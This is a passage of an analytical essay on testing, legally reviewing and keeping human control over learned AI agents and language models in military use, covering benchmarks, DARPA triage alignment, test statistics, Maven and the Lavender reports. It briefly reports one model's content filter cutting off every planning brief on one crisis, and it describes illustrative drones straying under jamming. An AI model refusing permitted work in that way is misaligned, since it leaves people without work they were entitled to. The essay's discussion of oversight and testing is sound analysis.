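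*Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) makes the boldest claim, reporting that its models raised "doctrine consistency" from 68% with manual review to 91%. This is the developers' own figure, and their description of the training material gives reason to doubt the work. The material is said to total two billion tokens (words and word fragments) from 336 doctrine publications, or about six million tokens per publication, which is far longer than any normal field manual.

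Johns, Jin and Zhang (2026) report less encouraging results in *ARMOR 2025*. They tested 21 commercial models on 519 prompts based on the law of war, rules of engagement and US military ethics regulations, measured accuracy and refusals, and found what they call critical gaps.

The most detailed evidence is about planning. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on mission analysis, the step in US joint planning where a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. The models wrote briefs of up to 3,000 words, each based on ten to twelve documents about one of ten fictional crises. Another language model graded the briefs against a total of 1,257 pass-or-fail items that experts had written for the ten crises.

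The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across the models, briefs contained 58% of the required points that a single document stated outright, 49% of those that combined several facts, and 33% of those that the model had to infer. One inferred point concerned a US operation to protect civilians in Cuba. The planners also had orders to prepare for regime change, but only if the national leadership later approved it. A good brief had to recognise the tension between these tasks and keep them separate.

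Models did best on constraints and restraints, where they included 72% of the required points. This is encouraging for rules of engagement, which usually appear in the documents. Models did worst on the information a commander would need for coming decisions, at 31%. At least 60% of the failures on required points were omissions, which an officer could easily overlook because they add nothing false to the brief. Models also made about a quarter of the mistakes the experts had listed, or roughly four per brief. These included treating an uncertain attribution as confirmed. Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off every brief on one crisis and four out of five on another.

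No human staff wrote briefs for comparison, so nobody knows whether a tired planning team would score higher than 62%. The grading also shows how much doctrine depends on judgement. When four qualified planners graded a sample, their average agreement was 0.43, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. If trained planners disagree this much about whether a brief meets a written requirement, no encoding of doctrine will satisfy all of them.

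### Copying the judgement of trusted people

Doctrine expects officers to fill its gaps with judgement, so DARPA has tried to copy the judgement of particular people. Its In the Moment programme began in 2022 with battlefield triage, deciding which casualties to treat first. Turek (2024), writing for the programme, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. According to DARPA's *In the Moment*, the programme deals with high-stakes decisions on which experts disagree, whereas most alignment research has concerned low-stakes settings such as chat.

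Researchers begin by measuring how a person decides. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes triage scenarios in which each answer reflects a high or low level of an attribute, such as risk aversion. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) turns each person's answers into a probability distribution instead of one score, because a medic who usually tries to save the most lives will not do so every time.

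The next step is to make a language model decide in the same way. The desired attributes can be described in its prompt, but *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) reports that this worked poorly when the target was a low level of an attribute, because the models tended to favour high levels. Having the model rate each option and then using a formula to choose between them worked better. If the target is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model rates one option 0.9 and the other 0.3, the formula selects the second because it is closer to the target. The model also gives reasons for its ratings, according to *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, an account by Kitware, one of the contractors. The approach might also suit doctrine, since officers could inspect the ratings and set the target themselves.

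Some preferences that people trust do not belong in a military agent. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief is the more seriously injured of two patients. An unaligned model treats him first for that reason, but a model set to give great weight to what people deserve might make him wait. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons may decide the order in which wounded soldiers are treated. An agent that copied a medic's preference for treating more deserving patients first could therefore break the law on a battlefield, even if that medic trusted it fully.

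When DARPA (2022) launched the programme, it planned to show triage professionals decisions by aligned algorithms, unaligned algorithms and a human, without saying which was which, and ask whom they would delegate to. In a first trial with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, Cohn and colleagues found no significant relationship between alignment and trust. They then shortened the scenarios and added scores for the severity of injuries. This time alignment predicted trust and delegation for the priority people give to saving the most lives, but not for the priority they give to patients' later quality of life. When the researchers scored the same data by a new method, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes. Because they developed that method after seeing the earlier result, the finding needs confirmation on new data.

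A later study gives stronger support. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues analysed results from 64 US military medical staff. Most were probably combat medics, who made up 52 of the 75 people recruited. The attributes studied included how far people favour patients from their own unit and how much they protect themselves under threat. When the staff had to choose between an aligned and an unaligned algorithm, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. Kitware says the programme's second phase has a target of 85%, up from 60%, and extends the work to cyber defence and to delegation without a human in the loop.

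The trust ratings were more weakly related to alignment. The correlation was about 0.22, so alignment accounted for only around 5% of the variation in trust. The two results are compatible, because a small but consistent preference can decide most choices between two options. But the medics had to pick one of the algorithms and could not reject both and treat the patients themselves.

British medics took part in similar trials in October 2025 and learned only afterwards that they had been judging AI. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, an article by the UK defence ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, said in March 2026 that analysis was still under way.

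People in these studies seem to prefer an agent that decides as they would. That preference does little harm when several answers are acceptable. But a medic who underestimates internal bleeding may prefer an agent that makes the same mistake, and her trust will rise without matching the agent's reliability any better. Aligning agents to individuals also reduces consistency, which is one of the purposes of doctrine. If six medics in a battalion each have an agent that copies their own priorities, the order of treatment will depend on whose agent reaches the casualties first.

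## What evidence should be required before a learned agent is fielded?

However engineers build doctrine into an agent, somebody has to check that the method worked before soldiers depend on the agent. Armed forces already test missiles by deciding what the weapon must do, firing it in realistic conditions and counting the failures. Testers can follow the same steps with a learned agent, but the results support weaker conclusions.

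### Why a missile is easier to test

A missile's accuracy depends mostly on a few quantities, such as range, altitude and the target's speed. If it hits at 10 kilometres and at 20, engineers can usually infer from physics that it will hit at 15. They can't reason this way about a learned agent, which may behave well near two friendly vehicles and near four but do something strange near three. Nobody can list everything it might meet in a village, either. The Pentagon's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers testing during development, acknowledges that black-box software performs in unknown ways in untested scenarios.

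Enemies look for weaknesses, so they can turn a rare failure into a common one. Suppose an agent fails in one situation out of 10,000, when a roof has a certain arrangement of tarpaulins on it. Random trials will probably miss this. An enemy who finds the flaw can arrange tarpaulins that way on every roof, and the agent will then fail near those roofs almost every time. A force therefore needs testers who try to make the agent fail, as well as trials that sample ordinary conditions. It should keep the two sets of results separate, because failures the testers provoke don't show how often the agent fails in ordinary conditions.

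Retraining also creates a new system to test. Missiles built next year will be nearly identical to this year's, but retraining an agent to fix one fault adjusts the same parameters that produce the rest of its behaviour, so other behaviour may change too. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Pentagon's manual for operational testing of AI, says that even training twice on the same data can produce different models. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, a War on the Rocks commentary on US policy, argues that the older approach of "test now, deploy forever" is obsolete for generative models.

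The manual contains useful practices, such as having testers keep test data that the developers never see and that includes conditions unlike those in training. But when the Pentagon issued the manual in December 2024, it left out reinforcement learning and generative AI, planning to add them once test procedures had matured. The manual would therefore not have covered most of the agents in the previous two sections.

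### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose testers run 300 independent trials of an agent and see no failures. An agent with a true failure rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ chance of producing this result. If *p* is 1%, that chance is about 5%, or one in 20. The trials therefore rule out failure rates above about 1% at 95% confidence. An agent at that limit would fail about 100 times in 10,000 uses.

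A modern force can reach such numbers quickly. The US carried out 13,000 strikes in the 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, according to Pentagon data cited by War on the Rocks.

With no failures in *n* trials, the limit is roughly 3/*n*. The table gives the limits for several test results, all at 95% confidence.

| Test result | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures in 10,000 uses at that rate |
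|---|---|---|
| 11 trials, no failures | 24% | about 2,400 |
| 30 trials, no failures | 9.5% | about 950 |
| 300 trials, no failures | 1.0% | about 100 |
| 300 trials, one failure | 1.6% | about 160 |
| 30,000 trials, no failures | 0.01% | about 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. But the company commander at the bridge had only eleven good exercises to rely on, which is weak evidence even for similar conditions. If none of them included jamming, they gave her no evidence of how the drones would fly without a link.

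The calculation also assumes that the tr  conditions match those of the war. If 270 of the 300 trials took place in open country and 30 in towns, only those 30 directly measure performance in towns, where the upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5%. The trials must also be independent. If testers fly 30 trials a day for ten days, and the light on each day decides whether the agent sees its targets, the evidence is closer to that from ten independent trials than from 300. Ten trials without a failure leave open a failure rate of up to 26%.

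A simulator can run 30,000 trials cheaply, but the results put a bound on the agent's failure rate only in the simulator. Testers still need to repeat a sample of the simulated scenarios in the field to see whether the agent behaves the same way there.

Frequent updates leave little time for testing. In the Pentagon's AI strategy memo (2026), Hegseth ordered arrangements to get the latest commercial models to the force within 30 days of public release. If a test range can manage ten independent live trials a day, 300 trials would take the full 30 days, and 30,000 would take more than eight years. Language models that summarise documents don't need live trials, and testers can rerun thousands of old questions overnight. The reruns show whether old faults have come back, but a new version may fail on questions nobody has thought to ask.

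### RAND's findings and the case for a simpler rival

In their RAND study of operational-level command, Bunch and colleagues considered two kinds of risk from reinforcement learning. The technology might fail and cause the mission to fail, or the force might harm itself in trying to adopt it. They found that larger applications need more data, and that the Pentagon may be able to supply enough only for narrow tasks. They also expect the Pentagon to struggle to hire and keep specialists, because companies compete for them. A shortage of specialists would also weaken testing, because someone outside the development team has to understand how training can go wrong.

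Bunch and colleagues recommend that the Pentagon learn where reinforcement learning has an advantage over existing technology before trying to exploit it. A fielding test should therefore compare the learned agent with a simpler system. In the Army Research Laboratory's experiment with marines on two hills, a script matched or beat the learning agents only when it had longer sensor and weapon ranges than they did. If a script with better sensors can do the job, the force gets a system whose rules an engineer can read. Otherwise, the test shows how much the force gains by accepting the extra uncertainty of a learned agent.

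### Adding alignment to readiness levels

US agencies commonly rate new technology on a scale from 1, when the basic principle has been observed, to 9, when the finished system has worked in operations. Browne and Bailey (2025) point out in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that an AI model could reach level 7, a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

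The proposal includes five further gates that a system must pass. Alignment means its behaviour fits the commanders' goals, ethical limits and rules of engagement. Justified confidence means test results support relying on it. Governance covers monitoring, version control and a way to shut the system down. The remaining two gates concern the quality of its data and how well its users are prepared. Because the system needs a minimum score at every gate, high accuracy can't make up for a tendency to enter no-strike zones.

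Browne and Bailey suggest that an agent might pass the alignment gate if extensive testing shows no violation of certain constraints. They don't say which constraints or how many tests, and they acknowledge that deciding what is aligned enough is partly a value judgement. A usable threshold would need a rule, test conditions, a maximum violation rate and a confidence level. For the drones at the bridge, the threshold might be that they cross to the west of the road on no more than one flight in 1,000 when the radio link is jammed, at 95% confidence. To show this, testers would need about 3,000 flights under jamming without a violation. For a convention whose breach only causes delay, a force might accept one violation in 100, which would take about 300 flights without a violation to show.

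Testers should require a minimum success rate as well as an alignment threshold, and measure both in the same trials, because a drone could otherwise pass by never taking off. Browne and Bailey accept that tight constraints may make an agent less effective, but they lean towards caution because misaligned behaviour could be catastrophic. They would still let a force deploy a system that only partly meets one criterion if the need is urgent, the shortfall is known and the force takes steps to reduce the risk. Such a waiver should at least have an expiry date, because nearly every need looks urgent in wartime.

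Developers and testers can present their evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is trustworthy enough for a specific range of uses. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for components that learn from rewards. But *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) reports that each US service decides for itself what evidence is sufficient, including sample sizes and the attacks a system must withstand. If the Air Force certified software that predicts engine failures and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, the Navy wouldn't even have to read the Air Force's case. A common standard would save work, but each service should still test the system in its own conditions, since a ship's engine room may present conditions the model wasn't trained on.

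Browne and Bailey want independent evaluators to apply the gates, but in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the United States' independent test office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), reporting findings by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog, puts the number at 45 by that September. The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 a year later. Some left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or completed testing, and the GAO identified no weapon that had reached troops with an undetected fault. But the remaining staff said they each had more programmes, often outside their expertise. They also pointed to gaps in electronic warfare expertise, which an evaluator would need to examine what a drone does when the enemy jams its link.

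### Legal review of a weapon that changes

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. This duty applies when the state studies, develops, acquires or adopts one. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews new weapons under its own policy.

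Legal reviewers ask whether a treaty bans a weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether a force can aim it at a specific military objective and limit its effects. The answers hardly change over a rifle's lifetime, but the last one depends on test results when the weapon is a learned agent. Lawyers can approve an agent that distinguishes tanks from tractors in summer, on open ground, with a stated error rate, but that approval means little once the agent changes.

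A new warhead obviously calls for another legal review, but the need is easier to miss after retraining, which may not visibly change the weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross advised in a 2006 guide that states should also review weapons they modify after approval. Under a strict reading, every retrained version would count as a new weapon. That rule would be clear, but troops might have to keep using a version with a known fault while lawyers reviewed its replacement.

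Reviewers could instead approve a range of changes in advance. Engineers might be allowed to retrain a drone to recognise tanks under snow if the list of permitted targets stays the same and the new version passes the original tests and some new winter ones. Any other change would go back to the lawyers. This seems the most workable approach. An average error rate would be a poor limit, because a new version could become better at recognising tanks and worse at recognising ambulances while its average stayed the same. Reviewers should therefore set a separate error limit for each kind of protected person or object.

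An agent that keeps learning during operations is harder to approve, because after the first mission its policy is no longer the one the lawyers reviewed. They might accept such an agent if a fixed program restricted its area and targets so tightly that any behaviour within those limits would be lawful. That could work for a system that defends a ship against missiles in open sea, but in a town the lawyers would be approving behaviour that nobody had seen.

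Whichever approach a state takes, its lawyers need to know which version they are approving. The Pentagon's manual requires testers to state in their plans when and how often developers train a model, and which tests to repeat afterwards. Testers must also support ways to return to an earlier version if a fielded one misbehaves. Article 36 doesn't require states to publish their reviews, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers software that only recommends targets.

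### Testing the team

An agent that performs well alone may do badly with its operators. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, observe that testers have concentrated on the technology and neglected how it works with the people who use it. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, adds that technical measures may not reflect performance in operations. The Pentagon's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) advises testing calibrated trust and human-machine teaming during development, to avoid costly rework. However, the Pentagon acknowledges in its guidebook on autonomous systems that the available measures of teaming are neither comprehensive nor mature.

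Under the test manual, testers assess whether users can predict what a system will do, including when it leaves the conditions it was built for, and whether they can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. Some of this is straightforward to measure. For example, testers could pause an exercise, ask the company commander where her drones will be in two minutes, and compare her answer with where they go.

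The evidence should also include counts of right and wrong overrides. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and every override either corrects a wrong recommendation or turns a correct one into a mistake.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden (of 50) | 40 | 20 |
| Correct recommendations overridden (of 950) | 190 | 10 |
| Mistakes by the team | 200 | 40 |

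Suppose an agent working alone would make 50 mistakes. Operator A catches 40 of them but wrongly overrides 190 good recommendations, so together they make 200 mistakes. Operator B catches only 20 but wrongly overrides 10 good recommendations, for a total of 40 mistakes. A may still be the better choice if the agent's mistakes kill civilians and a wrong override only lets a target escape. She lets through 20 fewer of the agent's mistakes than B and wrongly overrides 180 more good recommendations, so she does less harm overall if one of the agent's mistakes is more than nine times as bad as a lost target.

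Testers need enough failures to measure how reliably the operator catches them. If an agent fails 1% of the time, 300 trials will produce only about three failures. Testers can plant more, which also lets the team practise handling them. But an operator who expects a planted failure every ten minutes will watch more closely than one who hasn't seen a failure for a month, so some trials should be long and mostly uneventful.

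Joint training can go further if the agent also learns from its team, which is called co-learning. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) simulates this, without human participants, for a planner and an AI agent who assess the proportionality of a cyberattack on air defences in a coastal city. In the model, the agent's authority changes at a rate of 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty. Trust starts at 0.40 and awareness at 0.25, so even if uncertainty were 1, which seems to be the top of the scale, authority would rise at first and could fall only after trust or awareness had dropped. In the simulation, trust collapsed faster than the oversight mechanism could reduce the agent's autonomy, and authority then dropped abruptly. The result depends on the chosen numbers, but it is a good reason to test how a team takes control back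 as well as how it hands control over.

Better understanding of an agent may not be enough, either. In an experiment cited by Maathuis and Cools, structured co-learning with a search-and-rescue robot improved people's understanding of the robot but not necessarily the team's performance. Co-learning also conflicts with testing, because an agent that adapts to each platoon becomes a different agent in each one. A force could avoid this by letting soldiers learn from a frozen agent, collecting their corrections, and using them to train a new version that goes through the tests again.

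No trial published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have counted how often a military team was right or wrong to override the learned agent it was due to use. The West Point experiment of 2025 measured how often cadets accepted incorrect advice and rejected correct advice, but they worked alone and the researchers randomly chose whether the advice was correct. The F-16 flights that DARPA announced in July would be a good opportunity to count right and wrong overrides, since a human on the loop can already intervene.

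### The cost of waiting

All this testing takes time, and soldiers may die in the meantime because they lack a better system. Hegseth made this argument in November 2025, saying the Pentagon meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." His January memo says the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". It lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and sets up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute.

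Fielding an agent before testing it is sometimes justified. Suppose a force flies 1,000 missions a month and makes a fatal mistake on 3% of them. A new agent would probably cut this rate to 1% but might raise it to 10%, and six months of testing would show which. Waiting for the tests results in 120 more fatal mistakes if the agent lowers the rate, while using it during those months causes 420 more if it raises the rate. The force should therefore field the agent immediately if the chance that it raises the rate is below 120/540, or about 22%.

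Now suppose the force monitors the agent closely and withdraws a bad one after a month. A bad agent then causes 70 extra mistakes instead of 420, and immediate fielding is the better choice unless the chance that the agent is bad exceeds about 63%. The case for speed is therefore much stronger when somebody is watching the results and can switch back. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of ten Pentagon AI projects. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether monitoring would continue after deployment, and six projects had identified risks in operational use. Some projects were at an early stage, but monitoring is hard to add later if the drone doesn't record what it did.

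Fielding an agent too soon can also waste the time it saves. War on the Rocks argues that when nobody has worked out how a model fails, operators learn not to trust it and then work around it.

The comparison with human soldiers also has some merit. Armies do not require recruits to pass 300 trials under fire, and crews of Patriot batteries and the USS Vincennes made fatal mistakes after ordinary training. It would be unreasonable to require that an agent never fail when the people it replaces do. A fairer test would give human crews the same scenarios and require the agent to do at least as well, particularly at sparing civilians.

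Armies need more direct evidence about a learned agent than about a recruit to justify the same confidence, because they already know a great deal about people in general. A soldier who has never seen a refugee camp will usually recognise one and understand why he shouldn't shoot at it. Copies of an agent also share the same mistakes, while soldiers tend to make different ones.

How much evidence is needed depends on what a failure would do. CNAS suggests adapting test safety rules to uncrewed systems, since a crash during a test doesn't kill a crew. By the same reasoning, a military could field some agents early in less dangerous roles. If the battalion had first used its drones as unarmed scouts and recorded their flights, it could have seen them turn west under jamming before arming them.

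## What kind of control can a human keep at machine speed?

Tests can show how a learned agent usually behaves, but a person still has to decide what it may attack on a particular day. She can keep control in four main ways, which differ in what she knows when she decides, what she decides, and what she can still stop.

### Four forms of control

| Form | What the human knows | What she decides | What she can stop |
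|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each strike | The proposed target and the evidence on her screen | Whether this strike goes ahead | Any strike, by doing nothing |
| Supervision with a veto | What the agent is doing now, as far as the display shows it | Whether to interrupt | Strikes she notices in time, while the link works |
| Limits set before launch | The conditions she expects in the area | Where, for how long and against what types of target | Nothing after launch, unless she keeps a link |
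| Command by intent | The purpose of the mission and the agent's record | The result she wants and the risks she accepts | Only what she has ruled out in advance, unless she keeps a link |

The first form keeps the human in the loop, and the second puts her on the loop. The other two can leave her out of the loop. Forces also combine these forms, as a Phalanx crew does when it switches the gun to automatic but keeps a veto.

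Approval and veto have opposite defaults, though they may look alike on a screen. Suppose an operator supervises 20 drones. Each one reports its target 30 seconds before it attacks, and she needs 15 seconds to judge whether the target is lawful. If five drones find a convoy at the same moment, she can judge only two of the targets. If the drones need her approval, the other three hold their fire and part of the convoy may escape, but if she has only a veto, those three attack targets that nobody has judged.

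Jamming removes both approval and veto. When the jammers cut the link at the bridge, the company commander had only the limits set before launch, and nobody had entered the road as a boundary. Some limits are more reliable than others. Ordinary software can enforce a 30-minute time limit, but a limit that restricts targets to enemy mortars is only as reliable as the classifier that recognises them.

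Under command by intent, the commander might tell the drones to keep the crossing open until the supply column has crossed. The drones would then choose whether to strike a mortar, a machine gun or a truck that may be carrying ammunition. She would know less about each strike than under any other form of control, and she would depend on how well the engineers had turned her purpose into something the agent could follow.

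### A thousand targets in a day

Accounts of war at machine speed often cite the opening of the Iran war. On 2 March 2026, two days into the campaign, General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the opening as "striking more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours". According to the Pentagon's transcript of the briefing, he also said the operation followed months, and in some cases years, of planning, and that the strikes had hit "hundreds of pre-planned targets".

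The Washington Post then connected the number to AI. Its report, whose opening appears in The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), said the military had used its most advanced AI yet "in order to strike a blistering 1,000 targets". The AI was the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, which had Claude embedded in it. But the Post credited the system with suggesting only "hundreds" of targets, as The Decoder notes. The claim had grown by September, when Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian summary of a later Post article, said the military had used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about a thousand targets.

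The public record therefore shows how many targets were struck in a day, but not how many new ones arose in a day. Staff may have had months to check many of the targets struck, but an old check can be out of date, since a building that was a barracks in November may house families by February.

As an illustration, if 1,000 targets arose in 24 hours, one reviewer working without pause would have about 86 seconds for each. Spending ten minutes on each would require about seven people working without pause, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. If two people had to check every target independently, it would require 42.

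These are small numbers for an air campaign. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024. It found that a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. A force that saves so many staff on finding targets can assign a few dozen to check them. If reviewers have only 86 seconds at this volume, it is mostly because somebody decided not to assign more.

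Targets seldom arrive evenly, though. If half of the thousand arrive in the first four hours, seven reviewers will finish 168 and leave 332 waiting. The last target in the queue will wait nearly eight hours, and a mobile missile launcher will probably have driven away by then. To keep up, the force would need 21 reviewers on duty throughout those four hours.

Extra staff don't help when a single decision has to be fast. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and appears 15 kilometres from a ship will reach it in 50 seconds. If each reviewer needs ten minutes, a hundred of them can't decide in time any more than one can. The crew can keep a veto, but most of the decision has to be made before the missile appears.

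Reviewers also need to see more than the final proposal. In Maven, image-recognition models draw a yellow box around a possible target and an analyst checks the label. The software then uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft or missiles that could strike the target, and the user can order the attack from the same screen. The Decoder, citing the Guardian, reports that the system also considers weapon stocks and uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike.

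Elise Annett and James Giordano, of the US National Defense University, argue in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* that approval of the final strike comes too late. By then algorithms may have positioned forces and prioritised targets in ways that narrow the human's choice. Suppose software ranks 200 possible targets and shows the staff the top 20. A careful reviewer can reject five of them, but she can't choose a more important target ranked 60th, because she never sees it.

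### Lavender

The best-known claims about hurried review come from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that Israel's military used an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected militants for assassination. Their intelligence sources said that Lavender's list had included up to 37,000 people and that the system was about 90% accurate (Fortune, 2024). Israel had previously allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment found that the target was a senior Hamas operative.

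According to a passage quoted in Longreads (2024), officers had sweeping approval to adopt the machine's lists early in the war. They did not have to check thoroughly why it had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. One source said staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and would personally spend about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure it was a man.

Checking only that each target is male would hardly reduce the error rate, however long the check took. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people on a list are there by mistake, and 20 of those 100 are women. The check removes the 20 women and leaves 80 mistakes among 980 people, so the error rate falls from 10% to about 8%. To catch the remaining mistakes, the reviewer would have to look at the evidence that each man belongs to Hamas, and automation bias makes her less likely to do so when she knows the machine is usually right.

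The IDF, Israel's military, denied the account in a statement to the Guardian, saying it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described the supposed system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. Its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm.

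These accounts conflict directly on whether the software predicts who is a militant. They conflict less on how people review targets, because the IDF describes what its rules require, while the sources describe what they say people did. An analyst can formally comply with an order to verify a target and still spend only 20 seconds on it. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the accounts partly consistent and argues that the ethical and legal issue is what happens between the machine's initial analysis and the strike. The IDF's statement gives no figures for how long analysts took or how many targets they rejected. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the military's systems.

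Some of the sources defended short checks as unavoidable. The Conversation cites an Israeli intelligence officer who reportedly said that having a human review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". Whether this is right depends on how long a proper review takes. Fifty analysts working eight hours a day could spend ten minutes on each of 37,000 people in about 15 days. If it takes five hours to establish that someone belongs to an armed group, the same analysts would need more than 460 days. A force in that position can hire more analysts or shorten the list. If it does neither and attacks anyway, human approval adds very little control.

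### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have tried to state what control requires apart from someone pressing a button. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions, adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility.

The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Testers can check this by changing a fact so that those people would have a reason to hold fire, then seeing whether the system does. Suppose a drone attacks a mortar crew in a test. The testers then replace the mortar with a farmer's drainpipe, or have the crew raise their hands to surrender. If the drone still attacks in both cases, it is responding to the shape of the tube rather than to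 the reasons that made the crew a lawful target.

The second condition, tracing, requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and must recognise that others can rightly hold them morally responsible for those effects.

Neither condition depends on how close the human is to the weapon. If the claims about Lavender are accurate, a human was in the loop for every target, but the check did not respond to the most important fact, whether the man was a militant. An analyst who did not know why the system had marked the man could not properly satisfy the tracing condition either. By contrast, a gun defending a ship in an empty sea may meet both conditions even if nobody approves its shots, because there is little to respond to except missiles and the captain understands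 what the gun will do.

The drones at the bridge failed the tracking condition when one of them burned a farm truck. They probably failed the tracing condition too, because no single person had enough of the knowledge it requires, although the company commander and the engineers had most of it between them. The commander knew that she was answerable for the drones but did not understand their policy. The engineers, who had trained the policy and knew how they had done it, knew nothing about the village. The law may still hold people responsible even if they fail this philosophical test.

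Tracking is the easier condition to measure. Testers could build 100 pairs of scenes that differ in one morally relevant fact and count how often the agent changes its action. If it held fire in 90 of the 100 scenes where it should have, the force would know roughly how well the agent tracked that kind of fact. Somebody would still have to decide whether 90 is enough, because the conditions set no threshold. They also leave open which reasons are relevant when the commander's wish to save her own troops conflicts with the safety of people in the village.

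### From control to command

Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command" in place of meaningful human control. In their view, such control assumes machines with little autonomy and a human who micromanages them, which becomes impractical as the number of robots per person rises and radio links grow slow or unreliable. In the Australian doctrine they draw on, control is authority over part of what subordinates do and is mainly about execution. Command includes what a commander has (responsibility, authority and accountability) and what she does (decision-making and leadership).

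One account describes mission command as four functions: establishing intent, settling roles and relationships, setting rules and constraints, and monitoring progress. A commander can do much of this with learned agents, for example by assigning a drone to a platoon and forbidding it to cross a road. However, she can monitor the drone only while she has a communications link to it, and telling it her intent helps only if it can use that information. Australian doctrine also makes the commander responsible for making sure that everyone under her understands the problem they are there to solve. She can check a sergeant's understanding by asking the sergeant to explain the plan back to her, but she can judge a drone's only from how it behaved in tests.

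Hepworth and colleagues note that the UN expert group on autonomous weapons has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new wording gives a commander more flexibility, but it keeps the word "control", and diplomats have not accepted command as a substitute.

Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, examines the difficulty of foreseeing what an agent might do in a chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*. People aren't morally responsible for outcomes they could not have foreseen, so a commander who answers for an agent must have had a chance to foresee its actions. The commander may not get that chance during the operation. An agent may act too fast for her to follow, or do so little for weeks that she stops paying attention. A large group of agents may do too much at once for her to track.

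Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directive, in which a patient decides what treatment she wants if she later becomes unable to choose. Before an operation, responsible commanders would decide what an agent may do, with expert advice and without time pressure. They would prepare by working with the agent in simulations, exercises and trials until they were confident that it could identify legitimate targets.

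The simulations would run at a speed that suits people. If a cyber defence makes 200 decisions in one second, a simulation slowed to ten seconds per decision would let the commander review them all in about 33 minutes. A 60-day undersea patrol might contain only 12 events that matter, and at ten minutes each she could review them in two hours. For a swarm, engineers would test many risky situations at high speed and show her the range of results. After an incident, investigators could compare the agent's actions with the directive.

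This is a practical way to give a commander foresight, but the medical analogy is weak. A patient decides about her own body, whereas a commander decides about other people who haven't consented. A doctor can also interpret a care directive when something unexpected happens, but on a mission without a link, only the agent is there to apply the control directive. Devitt accepts that a contract may not account for emergent behaviour (behaviour that nobody specified), and her chapter doesn't set the legal requirements or operating limits that a real directive would need.

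Annett and Giordano want to build the commander's preferences into the software. They divide an agent's behaviour into slow components, such as pursuing the mission's purpose, and fast ones, such as reacting to something new. A weighting function determines how strongly each component affects the agent's actions. A cautious commander might preserve the slow components and damp the fast ones, so that the agent keeps to its main task instead of pursuing every opportunity.

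They report no test of this idea. Speed also seems a poor guide to which behaviour needs restraint. Turning aside to attack a truck is a fast reaction, but so is holding fire when a child runs out from behind it. A setting that weakened all fast reactions could weaken both. The weights would have to depend on what each reaction is for, so engineers would still face the difficulty of encoding a commander's judgement.

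### Weapons hold, tight and free

A simpler proposal uses orders that soldiers already know. Air defence crews operate under a weapons control status, which a commander sets according to the mission, the threat and the surroundings:

- Weapons hold: fire only in self-defence or on a specific order.
- Weapons tight: fire only at targets positively identified as hostile.
- Weapons free: fire at any target not positively identified as friendly.

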